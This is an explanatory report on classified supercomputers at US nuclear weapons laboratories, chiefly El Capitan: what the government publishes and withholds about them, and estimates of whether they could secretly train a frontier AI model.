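# Classified supercomputing at US national laboratories and the possibility of secret government AI

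## Background: the laboratories, classified computing and what training a frontier model takes

The United States relies on very large computers to keep its nuclear weapons in working order. Three national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain those weapons. Their largest machines spend most of their service lives on classified networks, which are separated from public networks and open only to users with security clearances. The laboratories announce these machines, enter them in public speed rankings and release photographs before moving them to classified work, as Livermore did with its flagship, El Capitan.

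Computers of this kind can also train AI models, which raises the newer question of whether a government could build a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its time) in secret.

### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear explosive tests during the Cold War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). The last took place in September 1992. Congress passed a nine-month moratorium that year, President Clinton extended it in 1993, and he signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. The warheads stayed in service and aged, but the laboratories had lost their most direct way to check whether the weapons still worked.

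Simulation took over from nuclear testing. At a workshop in 1994, Victor Reis, the Energy Department official in charge of weapons work, told the laboratories that they had ten years to build good enough simulations. Otherwise the country would need to test again and probably could not, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia’s heritage in Advanced Simulation and Computing*. The government launched the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1995 and set up a computing programme to serve it, now called Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) (NNSA, 2024). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the semi-autonomous agency within the US Department of Energy that maintains the stockpile. The three laboratories had a history of competing, and the computing programme's executive committee adopted the slogan "One Program – Three Laboratories".

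The laboratories check their simulations against old test results and new experiments. They still carry out subcritical experiments in Nevada, which use plutonium but stop short of a nuclear explosion. From the start, the plan was to base confidence in the stockpile on what Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* calls "science-based validated simulation". Besides hardware, ASC pays for simulation codes, physics models, checks on the credibility of both, and the running of the computer centres, according to Sandia National Laboratories.

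The machines have to be so large partly because the work grows steeply as simulations become more detailed. A simulation divides a warhead into small cells and calculates what happens in each one over a series of short time steps. Halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions makes eight times as many cells, and many methods then also need time steps half as long, so the work grows about sixteenfold. Fine detail matters because the warheads are ageing. Rob Neely, who directs weapon simulation at Livermore, explains in Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024) that old materials and parts may not behave as expected, and that only detailed modelling can show whether this is a problem. The commercial market of the 1990s was not going to produce such computers in time. According to *High-Performance Computing for National Security*, a fact sheet on the Los Alamos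 part of the programme, the aim was to develop codes and hardware far faster than commercial demand would have done.

This rationale has survived a recent challenge. President Trump ordered a resumption of nuclear testing in October 2025, but in March 2026 a senior State Department official told senators that the government had not decided what form a testing programme would take, according to the Reuters text in Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright testified in May that he saw no technical need for explosive tests, because the heads of the laboratories had again certified the stockpile without them, though the president might want one for other reasons. TASS is the Russian state news agency and not a neutral source, but the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security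 Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) lists testing policy among the subjects of the same hearing. NNSA (2026) announced an underground blast in Nevada on 30 September, but the explosives were chemical and the stated purpose was to improve detection of small nuclear explosions. The laboratories thus have a sufficient public reason to buy the largest computers they can, and a purchase on its own is no sign of a hidden AI project.

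### Who owns, runs and uses the machines

The federal government owns the weapons laboratories, and private contractors operate them. NNSA supervises the contractors, and ASC pays for the supercomputers. The data in the table come from the Congressional Research Service, and the staff figures cover people in the nuclear weapons mission in fiscal year 2022.

| Laboratory | Part in weapons work | Operating contractor | Staff |
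|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designs the nuclear explosive; makes some components | Triad National Security (Battelle, Texas A&M, University of California) | 11,280 |
| Lawrence Livermore, California | Designs the nuclear explosive | Lawrence Livermore National Security (a group including Bechtel and the University of California) | 7,700 |
| Sandia, New Mexico and California | Designs the non-nuclear parts and fits the weapon together as a system | A subsidiary of Honeywell | 14,140 |

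Few of the people involved are civil servants. NNSA's budget request for 2027 provides for 1,992 full-time federal posts, while its contractors employ about 65,500 workers, according to the Department of Energy (2025). Anyone who wanted to use a laboratory machine for a secret purpose would need company and university employees with clearances to cooperate.

The three laboratories share their machines. Researchers from all three run simulations on the flagship at Livermore, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Access Prerequisites* also provides for users from elsewhere in the Department of Energy, on both the classified and open sides. There are limits on the jobs that each user may run.

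### What a classified network is

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's arrangements are the easiest to describe because it publishes much of its user documentation, while most of the equivalent information for Los Alamos and Sandia requires a login. Livermore has an open computing facility and a secure one, which it describes as "physically isolated" from the open one. No cable carries ordinary two-way traffic between them. Users of the secure facility need a clearance, an account and a connection to a special network. The two networks can still be used in the same building, since the laboratory has shared offices where cleared visitors can find workstations for both.

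Restricted Data is the legal category for US nuclear weapons information, which the law automatically treats as classified from the moment it exists. Livermore's secure facility may hold it up to Secret level, including two of the subcategories for particularly sensitive weapons information.

Data can cross the gap under rules in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's file transfer manual. Moving files into the classified systems is fairly easy, since any user can obtain authorisation and a one-way link usually delivers a file within 10 to 15 minutes. The user must start the transfer from a computer on the laboratory's site.

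Moving files out of a classified system is harder than moving them in. Users have to specify the kinds of file they want to move, get approval from a division or department head, and renew their account every year. A derivative classifier, an employee with the authority to judge whether material is secret, then inspects the files, and operators move the approved ones across on tape. Only text files can leave this way, and images and films have a separate process.

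These rules were written for weapons physicists, but under the ordinary procedure they would also keep an AI model trained inside the secure facility from leaving, because a reviewer could not read through its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Training data could go in with little formality, but its size would make it awkward to move. Ten trillion tokens (the word fragments in which developers count text) take up roughly 40 terabytes at four bytes each, while the one-way link service holds 1 terabyte and the tape service holds 3. A laboratory serious about training a model would presumably carry the data in on disks.

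### What a frontier training run needs

Developers build a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a vast body of text and code, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further. For frontier models, this now includes long periods of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever succeeded. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a job. A government can copy a company's model onto a classified network and run it there on a modest number of chips, which is much easier than training a frontier model in secret.

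A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is usually given as a total number of FLOP, and a machine's speed as a rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s. A speed figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. Weapons simulation usually needs 64 bits, while AI training mostly needs only 16 or 8, and chips run much faster at these lower precisions.

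Suppose a developer has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so together they peak at 10 exaFLOP/s. No training run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other, and some break down. The share of peak speed that a run does achieve is its utilisation. At a utilisation of 40 per cent the machine delivers 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that adds up to:

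4 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 7.8 × 10^6 s ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

At 64-bit precision, the same chips would peak at about 0.7 exaFLOP/s, roughly a fifteenth of the 16-bit figure, so comparing the headline speeds of a weapons computer and an AI cluster can be very misleading. To compare machines with different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the peak performance of an H100 at the same precision counts as two.

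The chips also need electricity and cooling on an industrial scale, and a network fast enough to make thousands of them act as one computer. *The Road to El Capitan*, by Auten and Epperly, describes how Livermore had to bring new power and cooling to the site, a project with a $100 million budget, before it could install El Capitan. The laboratory had smaller test machines running from 2021, finished the construction in 2022, and brought the full system online in 2024. Contract workers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise installed it, and engineers from the chip maker AMD worked with laboratory staff on the software. Many people outside government therefore know about a machine like this years before it does any classified work.

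A training run also needs people who know how to train models at this scale. The laboratories have long experience with enormous computers, but most specialists in frontier training work for a handful of companies. A run can also occupy most of a machine for months, with pauses only to save progress and replace broken parts. On a computer shared with weapons calculations, some users would have to give up their turns and would notice the delay.

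### What a government might hide, and from whom

A "secret government AI" could involve several different kinds of secret. A government might hide the existence of a computer (an undeclared machine). It would then have to hide the building, the power supply and a large order of chips, and keep the suppliers from revealing what they know.

The government might instead acknowledge the computer without disclosing what it is used for, which is called undisclosed use. The weapons laboratories do this every day. The public knows that their classified machines simulate nuclear weapons but does not know which calculations they run. Openness about the hardware may serve the laboratories' mission, since deterrence depends on rivals believing that the weapons work.

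A state might instead hide the model, either its existence or its capabilities. A model is a set of files and leaves no trace on a satellite image. A state could train one on an undeclared machine, on a publicly known laboratory computer, or in a data centre rented from a company. It could also admit to having a model but withhold the test results that show its capabilities. A state that hides one of these things may fail to hide the others. A rival might find the building and still know nothing about the model, or learn about the model through a leak from the training team without learning where the building is.

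How secret a project is depends on whom it is being hidden from. The public sees the least. Congress authorises and funds NNSA every year, and some of its members and staff can read classified material, so a few committees may know about a programme that no newspaper has reported. Allies may share intelligence or supply parts. Rivals have satellites and spies, and may know about a project that the country's own citizens do not, though the reverse is also possible.

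The question is whether the United States or another Western state could train a frontier model on undisclosed compute and, if so, whether it could hide the machine, how the machine is used, or the model, from whom, and for how long.

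## What the government publishes about its classified supercomputers and what it withholds

El Capitan is the easiest classified machine to follow because NNSA, Livermore and the companies that built it published documents at every stage from the contract to the move onto the classified network. Some publishing has continued since the move. Read in order, the documents show fairly precisely where disclosure stops.

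### El Capitan from the contract to the classified network

The call for proposals went out in spring 2018, and on 13 August 2019 NNSA announced a $600 million contract with the supercomputer maker Cray. Cray was to deliver the machine in late 2022, and it would sustain more than 1.5 exaFLOP/s in work on the nuclear stockpile, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019). Exchange Monitor's *Cray Gets $600M NNSA Contract to Build El Capitan Exascale Computer* reports that NNSA did not release the detailed terms or the number of companies that had responded to the call at the time.

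Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Cray soon afterwards and announced in March 2020 that AMD would supply the chips, raising the planned speed to 2 exaFLOP/s, over 30 per cent above the first estimate. In the press release, HPE (2020) said one purpose was to modernise ageing warheads and listed AI among the newer kinds of work that researchers would try. Readers of the trade press therefore knew, four years before the main hardware arrived, who was building the computer, roughly how fast it would be and broadly what it was for.

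NNSA (2022) also reported that it had raised the power supply of Livermore's computing centre from 45 to 85 megawatts, with new transmission lines, switches and substations, and had more than doubled its cooling capacity. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025), the laboratory's report on getting El Capitan ready for classified work, gives the machine's timeline. The first compute blades (the trays that hold the processors) arrived in March 2024 and the last in May. Administrators got access in June, and the first users followed on an unclassified network. Livermore accepted the finished machine in October.

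On 18 November 2024 the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, put El Capitan first at 1.742 exaFLOP/s. The ranking uses High Performance Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a huge system of linear equations. NNSA explained that the equations are random and that the speed is the number of operations, given by a standard formula, divided by the time taken. Because the equations have nothing to do with weapons, NNSA could publish the result without revealing anything about a warhead.

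Officials also announced in advance when El Capitan would move to the classified network. During a press tour in December 2024, they told reporters that it would move in the middle of March, according to *Wrap up* (Salem, 2024). *The fastest in the world* (Livermore Vine, 2025), a local newspaper's account of the public dedication on 9 January 2025, also gave March as the month. On 13 March, *El Capitan Systems* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025) told the computing centre's users that the move would start on 17 March. The machine's large file system would start empty, so users had to save elsewhere anything they wanted to keep. Regular production work would begin in September.

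The changeover may have been less abrupt than a single date suggests. England and colleagues listed finishing work for the Gordon Bell Prize, before a 15 April deadline, among the first activities around the move. Entrants for this annual supercomputing research award publish their results. LLNL (2026), the laboratory's annual report, places the prize-winning project, a tsunami warning system, before classified operations. Perhaps the team had finished its large runs by 17 March and only had the paper to write, or perhaps classified operations began some weeks after the machine changed networks.

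LLNL continued to publish hardware details after the move. *El Capitan*, its public web page for users, places the machine in the secure facility and lists its 11,520 nodes (the separate computers that make up the whole), 46,080 AMD chips, operating system and rules for scheduling work. Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer* counted 11,136 nodes and 44,544 chips at the time of the first ranking. These public figures show that the machine has grown by 384 nodes, or 3.4 per cent.

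Eight months after the move, TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) listed a remeasured speed of 1.809 exaFLOP/s. The measurement may be older, since the laboratory told journalists in 2024 that it planned one more full test before the machine went onto the classified network. The speed rose by just under 4 per cent, close to the increase in the number of chips, so the second test probably used the enlarged machine.

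### The readiness report of 2025

NNSA set Livermore a formal milestone of certifying that El Capitan was ready for the classified computing environment. The report by LeGendre and Bertsch, dated July 2025 and issued in August, documents that the laboratory met it. The report covers delivery, software, testing, documentation and a few demonstration runs in under ten pages.

The paper lists the tests that the laboratory ran on El Capitan before accepting it, thirteen named programs and a series of smaller ones, but does not give the results. The programs include simulations of galaxies, molecules, fluids and the Earth's climate, and one, LBANN, runs an artificial neural network. Nuclear secrecy is an unlikely reason for leaving out the results, because these are ordinary scientific programs. The results may have been omitted because a supplier's performance against its contract is commercially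 sensitive, or just to keep the summary short. Outsiders therefore lack the LBANN result, which would have helped them judge how well El Capitan handles neural networks.

The chart of job sizes is more revealing. It gives the number of jobs (pieces of work that users submit) by size from 1 January to 16 March 2025, the day before the move began. The laboratory had several more months of data by the time the report appeared, but LeGendre and Bertsch chose to end the chart when the machine left the open network. Their caption describes the period as "before swing to SCF", the secure computing facility. The laboratory evidently publishes usage figures only for the period when a machine is on an open network.

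This matters for detecting AI training because a run that held most of the machine for months would probably stand out in such a chart among physicists' many jobs of different sizes. The public rules limit an ordinary job on El Capitan to 4,150 nodes, about a third of the machine, for 24 hours, and users have to request special time for anything larger. Outsiders cannot see who has received an exception.

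The report describes three simulation codes, all unclassified:

- Ares calculated how two fluids mix when a heavy one pushes into a light one, using 97.5 billion cells. On 2,048 nodes it achieved four times the throughput that Sierra, Livermore's previous flagship, had managed on 4,096.
- Marbl simulated an experiment in which a shock wave sets off swirling at the boundary between two materials.
- Miranda simulated a wind tunnel at high resolution on 4,096 nodes.

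NNSA's milestone called for "at least three unclassified ASC applications", so the laboratory could pass the test, and document it in public, without running a classified code. The absence of weapons codes from the report therefore reflects how NNSA designed the test, not cuts made when the report was written.

LeGendre and Bertsch write only one sentence about the work that had begun by then: "Classified early users are actively running on the system." They do not say how many users there were, which laboratories they came from or what they were studying.

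Some restrictions have little to do with nuclear weapons. LLNL limits part of its documentation to people with accounts. *Using El Capitan Systems*, its public user guide, also asks anyone who has used test versions of software to submit papers, presentations and data for review before releasing them. Because the request is tied to test software, it is probably meant to protect the suppliers' products and reputation. It covers the whole family of related machines, including those used only for open research.

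### What is public and what is not

The table lists what Livermore and its partners have published about El Capitan and what they have left out. The omitted details in the right-hand column are not necessarily classified, since some could appear in a budget document or an audit. The list of purposes comes from LLNL, the electricity figure from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, and the result at mixed precision (a test that allows fewer than 64 bits for much of the work) from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

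| Subject | Public | Not public in the laboratory's account |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and cost | HPE and AMD; $600 million contract | Detailed terms; number of companies that responded |
| Location and power | Livermore, California; 29.7 megawatts in the ranking | None that stands out |
| Hardware | 11,520 nodes; 46,080 chips; network and operating system | None that stands out |
| Speed | 1.809 exaFLOP/s at 64-bit precision; 16.7 at mixed precision | Results of the acceptance tests |
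| Purpose | Weapons simulation, fusion, materials, nonproliferation, counterterrorism | The particular calculations and their results |
| Codes | Ares, Marbl, Miranda and other unclassified codes | Classified codes |
| Use of time | Three laboratories share it; job limits | Division of time between projects; job sizes since 17 March 2025 |
| AI | AI is an acknowledged use | Models, training data and compute used in classified AI work |

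The government publishes some information about AI on its classified supercomputers and withholds some. Livermore has been open about wanting to use El Capitan for AI. In its annual report for 2024, it wrote that simulations would run together with large machine-learning tools for stockpile work. ITPro's *El Capitan powers up, becomes fastest supercomputer in the world* mentions plans for AI assistants trained on classified data. At the launch in January 2025, an official spoke of "a huge amount of work on AI and machine learning", according to Nextgov/FCW's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). Capacity's *El Capitan topples Frontier as a new exascale supercomputer leads the Top500* reported in November 2024 that the machine was already supporting classified AI projects, but it was still on an open network then, so the article was more likely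 describing plans.

The laboratory has also published detailed results from unclassified AI work on El Capitan. LLNL (2025) described ElMerFold, a project that used the machine to predict the shapes of proteins. It produced more than 2,400 structures per second and cut an eight-day computation to about 11 hours. Its output helped train OpenFold3, a public model. There is no comparable public account of classified AI work, and even the rough size of the largest model is undisclosed.

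The laboratory's public statements on how it divides El Capitan's time are just as general. Bronis de Supinski, the computing centre's chief technology officer, said that the machine would go "nearly exclusively" to stockpile stewardship, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to get 200 petaflops Tuolumne supercomputer*. That seems to rule out handing it to another agency for a year, but a language model for weapons designers would count as stockpile work. Livermore could train a large one without contradicting its public statements, and it is not known whether it has.

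### Sequoia, Lynx and the other classified machines

Livermore took an earlier flagship, Sequoia, through almost the same steps as El Capitan. IBM delivered Sequoia in early 2012, and it ranked first in the TOP500 that June, when 20 petaFLOP/s (a fiftieth of an exaFLOP/s) was a remarkable speed. In April 2013 NNSA announced that Sequoia had completed its move to classified work (Johnston, 2013, *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*).

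Scientists used the months in between for open research. A Los Alamos group simulated turbulence, a Sandia group studied the metal tantalum, and Livermore researchers modelled both laser fusion and the electrical signals of the human heart. NNSA and IBM needed this period as well as the scientists, because it let them find faults and tune the system before it became classified. Repairs are harder afterwards. Auten and Epperly note that staff have to handle compiler bugs with particular care on classified systems when the hardware companies help to fix them. (A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions for the machine.)

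The laboratory kept a smaller sister machine of each flagship for unclassified research. Sequoia had Vulcan, and El Capitan has Tuolumne, which is built from the same parts at a tenth of the size. Outsiders can therefore keep learning what the hardware can do after the large machine disappears from the scientific literature. The open period has become shorter, though. Sequoia's move to classified work was announced ten months after its first ranking, while El Capitan moved after four months.

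NNSA also announces less spectacular machines. Lynx, a 952-node cluster at Livermore, became public in July 2025 and began operating in June 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* names Dell, Intel and the network company Cornelis as suppliers. Matt Leininger, a computing strategist at the laboratory, told the outlet that Lynx would handle some classified work, but did not say how much. He said his colleagues were still trying to work out how to fit AI into it.

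Livermore lists its classified computers in a public table alongside its unclassified ones. The entry for Bengal, a classified machine, gives its node count (1,158), its processors and the year it was installed. Los Alamos's older machine Cielo also had a published guide, *Cielo Computational Environment Usage Model*, written mainly for people working in secure environments.

This is good evidence that the weapons laboratories normally acknowledge their large computers. It cannot prove that they acknowledge all of them, and it is weak evidence about the intelligence agencies, which have run unannounced computers.

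### The TOP500 and China's unlisted machines

Appearing in the TOP500 is voluntary. The organisers publish the ranking every June and November, using results from the computers' owners and makers. Owners can submit a result from only part of a machine. The Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois took second place in 2024 with only 87 per cent of the machine running, according to Tom's Hardware.

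El Capitan held first place until June 2026, when a Chinese computer called LineShine entered the list for the first time, at 2.198 exaFLOP/s. El Capitan dropped to second with its speed unchanged, and it was still second in November, when TOP500 (2026) recorded no movement in the top ten. LineShine has 13.8 million processor cores and draws about 42 megawatts, so small size does not explain its earlier absence from the list.

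China had been withdrawing from the ranking for years. According to TOP500, it had 63 computers on the November 2024 list and 46 on the next, with no new machines on either. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026), citing Chinese state media, reported that the count was down to 18 by November 2026. Old machines drop off as the entry threshold rises, and China was not submitting replacements. The Express Tribune (2026) described LineShine as the country's first listing in three years.

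Hardly anyone in the field concluded that China had stopped building supercomputers. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) stated that the country was known to have several machines of El Capitan's class, meaning above one exaFLOP/s. Science Japan reported this more cautiously, as something people said. Tom's Hardware attributed China's silence to fear of American sanctions but did not name a source. The Associated Press's *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026) wrote that the five exascale machines on the TOP500 list were the only publicly verified ones in the world.

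Some of the evidence for the unlisted machines came from Chinese scientists. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize for simulating a quantum circuit on a new Sunway supercomputer that was not in the ranking. The team's paper had to describe the hardware and the speed of the calculation, so specialists could infer the machine's rough size, but not how many others existed or how fast each would be on the standard test.

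China kept its new machines out of the ranking, but some of its scientists published work done on them, so a foreign analyst could learn what at least some of the computing time was used for. Livermore publishes El Capitan's speed but none of the work done on it since March 2025.

The ranking is an even poorer guide to AI computers. Most of the new hardware goes into commercial AI data centres, whose owners rarely submit results, as Tom's Hardware pointed out when the November 2026 list had only 27 new entries. The research group Epoch AI tracks 96 of these sites by other means. The two largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, together have the computing power of about 2.1 million H100 chips, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), but neither is in the top ten. Many AI computers are missing from the list, so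 the absence of a government one would not be suspicious.

### Why the government discloses so much

No official document gives a single reason for this openness, so the motives must be inferred from what the agencies and companies do. Part of the reason is legal, since the Federal Acquisition Regulation generally requires agencies to advertise large purchases, with an exception where the notice itself would endanger national security. An agency buying a supercomputer for a known weapons programme has little need for that exception, and open competition draws more bids. An agency could more easily justify the exception for a secret AI programme, or it could avoid a conspicuous purchase by taking over a machine the government already had.

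Supercomputer suppliers want publicity. HPE called El Capitan the world's fastest supercomputer in March 2020, long before the machine was built, and was still advertising its first-place ranking more than five years later (HPE, 2025). Such a record is valuable to a company that sells supercomputers to universities and governments. A maker of AI chips needs it less, because its main customers are cloud companies that buy in enormous quantities. It could probably keep quiet about one government order without losing business.

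The laboratories also have to recruit. Livermore reported that its staff collected prizes, gave talks and advised students on their CVs at the supercomputing conference in November 2025, which drew more than 16,000 people. Young programmers are presumably more willing to join a classified programme if they know that it has one of the fastest computers in the world. The same would be true of AI researchers, but they would also want to know about the models, and a secret project could tell them very little before they had clearances. The laboratories could instead hire them for unclassified work on a machine like Tuolumne and move them to the secret project later.

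Another reason for the open period is that the suppliers' engineers and outside scientists can test a new machine without clearances. El Capitan used a new kind of chip and new storage hardware, and it was the largest system yet to run Livermore's own scheduling software, so many things could have gone wrong. An AI cluster of a standard commercial design would need less testing, because private customers would already have found many of the faults. If the government ordered an unusual design, it would have to either accept an open period or find enough cleared engineers at the start.

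Deterrence is the hardest motive to apply to AI. NNSA calls El Capitan a critical part of keeping a "credible nuclear deterrent", and the agency can show rivals the computer without revealing the calculations. A government with a powerful AI model might want to impress its rivals in the same way. But it might keep the model secret for fear that an announcement would speed up their projects or attract spies to the model's weights.

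Except for recruiting AI researchers, these motives mostly concern the computer itself, so they give the government little reason to disclose what runs on it. If officials handled an AI training machine as they handled El Capitan, they would probably announce the contract, the chips and the speed, then stop publishing job sizes the day it moved to a classified network.

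## Whether the laboratory machines could train a frontier model

Outsiders cannot see which jobs run on El Capitan, but they know its chips in detail. They can therefore estimate how much training compute the machine could provide in a few months and compare that with estimates for models that companies have released.

### The calculation for El Capitan

The calculation takes the same form as the earlier example with 10,000 H100 chips: chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds.

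Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems*, a public hardware list, reports 44,544 chips for El Capitan, the same number as in its first ranking. The later total is about 3 per cent higher, so 44,544 is the more cautious figure.

AMD (2025) rates the chip, the MI300A, at 980.6 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The data sheet also lists twice that speed for "sparsity", where the chip skips zeros that fall in a regular pattern. Developers do not normally train large models this way, so the lower figure applies.

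The 35 per cent utilisation is an assumption. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on up to 16,384 H100 chips. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds.

Peak: 44,544 × 9.806 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 4.37 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Sustained: 4.37 × 10^19 FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 1.53 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Total: 1.53 × 10^19 FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

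A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter (one adjustable weight) per token. By that rule, the total would be enough to train a model with a trillion parameters on about 22 trillion tokens of text. The next table shows how much this result depends on utilisation and precision.

| Utilisation over 100 days | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
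| 20 per cent | 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 35 per cent | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

The 8-bit column is optimistic, because a team that reached 35 per cent of peak at 16 bits would probably reach a smaller share at 8. The chip's peak speed doubles at 8 bits, but its memory and the network between nodes get no faster, and developers keep some steps that are sensitive to rounding at higher precision.

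El Capitan's result on the mixed-precision benchmark provides a rough check on the 35 per cent figure. The machine reached 16.7 exaFLOP/s, slightly more than the 15.3 that the calculation assumes. Benchmark teams tune the machine for a single short test, so the result makes 35 per cent plausible for the hardware but does not show that a training team could sustain it for months.

### How that compares with known models

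Epoch AI estimates the training compute of large models from whatever their developers have revealed and labels each estimate by confidence. It puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but labels that estimate "speculative". The largest training run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The developers of the closed frontier models of 2026 have not published comparable numbers. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives one writer's guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading model of 2026. That is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

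| Model | Released | Estimated compute | Time on all of El Capitan (16 bits, 35 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 15 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 29 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP (speculative) | 114 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 379 days |
| Frontier model of 2026 | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP (forum guess) | 2.7 years |

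El Capitan had enough raw compute to train a model near the frontier when it moved to the classified network in March 2025. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3, to February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. El Capitan could still train a model above that threshold, but the model would no longer be at the frontier.

The comparison slightly understates what the laboratory could do, because training methods have improved since 2023 and the same amount of compute now produces a better model. How much a government team would gain depends on how many of the improvements it knows about, since companies keep many of theirs secret.

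The gap is wider for whole sites than for single models. The MI300A and the H100 have almost the same 16-bit speed, so El Capitan's MI300As amount to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 and the Stargate site in Abilene together have nearly 50 times as many. A site with a million H100-equivalents could do El Capitan's 100-day run in four or five days at the same utilisation.

Comparing electricity use gives much the same result. El Capitan drew 29.7 megawatts in its ranked test, while Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. However, the Colossus 2 figure is the capacity of a whole site, while the El Capitan figure covers one computer.

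### Why the headline speed misleads

El Capitan's best-known figure, 1.742 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits, greatly understates its capacity for AI work, because its 16-bit peak is 25 times as high.

The title that came with the figure, "world's fastest supercomputer", is misleading in the opposite direction. It suggests that nobody else had more computing power, when several companies had more of the kind that AI training needs. The benchmark also overstates how well the machine would train a model. El Capitan reached 62 per cent of its official 64-bit peak on Linpack, and applying that percentage to a training run would nearly double the estimate above.

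Lux, an AI computer that opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in November 2026, shows that a machine's Top500 rank is a poor guide to its AI capacity. It ranked 14th, with about an eighth of El Capitan's speed on the list's benchmark, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). In 8-bit arithmetic, Lux peaks at 20 exaFLOP/s, almost a quarter of El Capitan's 87, with less than a tenth of the chips.

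### Training experiments on laboratory machines

A machine's peak speed is useful for training only if software can keep tens of thousands of chips busy on one model. Researchers have tested this publicly, mostly on Frontier, an unclassified machine at Oak Ridge. Frontier uses an older generation of AMD chips than El Capitan but the same kind of network.

TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) remarks in passing that Frontier has already trained trillion-parameter models. The best-known work of this kind was more modest. Dash and colleagues, in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023), wanted to know how to divide such a model among chips, since it is far too large for one. They combined three methods:

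- Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic of a single layer among several chips.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, which pass their results along.
- Data parallelism makes copies of the whole arrangement and feeds each copy different text.

The team searched for the best mixture and reached 38 per cent of peak speed for a model with 22 billion parameters, 36 per cent for 175 billion and 32 per cent for a trillion. For the largest model they used up to 3,072 GPUs, about 4 per cent of Frontier's total (counting each of its chips as two GPUs). They lost no efficiency when they increased the number of GPUs and the amount of data together.

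In these tests, the researchers ran the model only long enough to measure its training speed. They estimated that a full run on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, close to what El Capitan could do in 100 days. At the measured speed, that run would take about 20 years on 3,072 GPUs, or about ten months on all of Frontier if efficiency stayed the same at 25 times the scale.

The 35 per cent figure might not hold at larger scale. In *Democratizing AI* (2024), Singh and colleagues tested AxoNN, an open-source training framework from a group led at the University of Maryland, on much larger parts of several machines. It sustained 620 petaFLOP/s, or 49 per cent of peak, on 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips of Perlmutter, a machine at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. On 32,768 of Frontier's GPUs it sustained 1.38 exaFLOP/s, only about 22 per cent of peak. The chips and networks differ,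 so size is not the only cause, but a first attempt to train one model on all of El Capitan might well be closer to 22 per cent than 35. Over 100 days, 22 per cent would still give about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the estimate for GPT-4.

A more recent test used nearly all of Aurora, the Argonne machine. Hatanpää and colleagues (2025) trained AERIS, a weather model built from the same kind of neural network as a language model, on 10,080 of Aurora's nodes and sustained 10.2 exaFLOP/s. At that speed, a 100-day run would perform 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But weather data and text put different loads on a network, and this test, too, measured speed over a short period.

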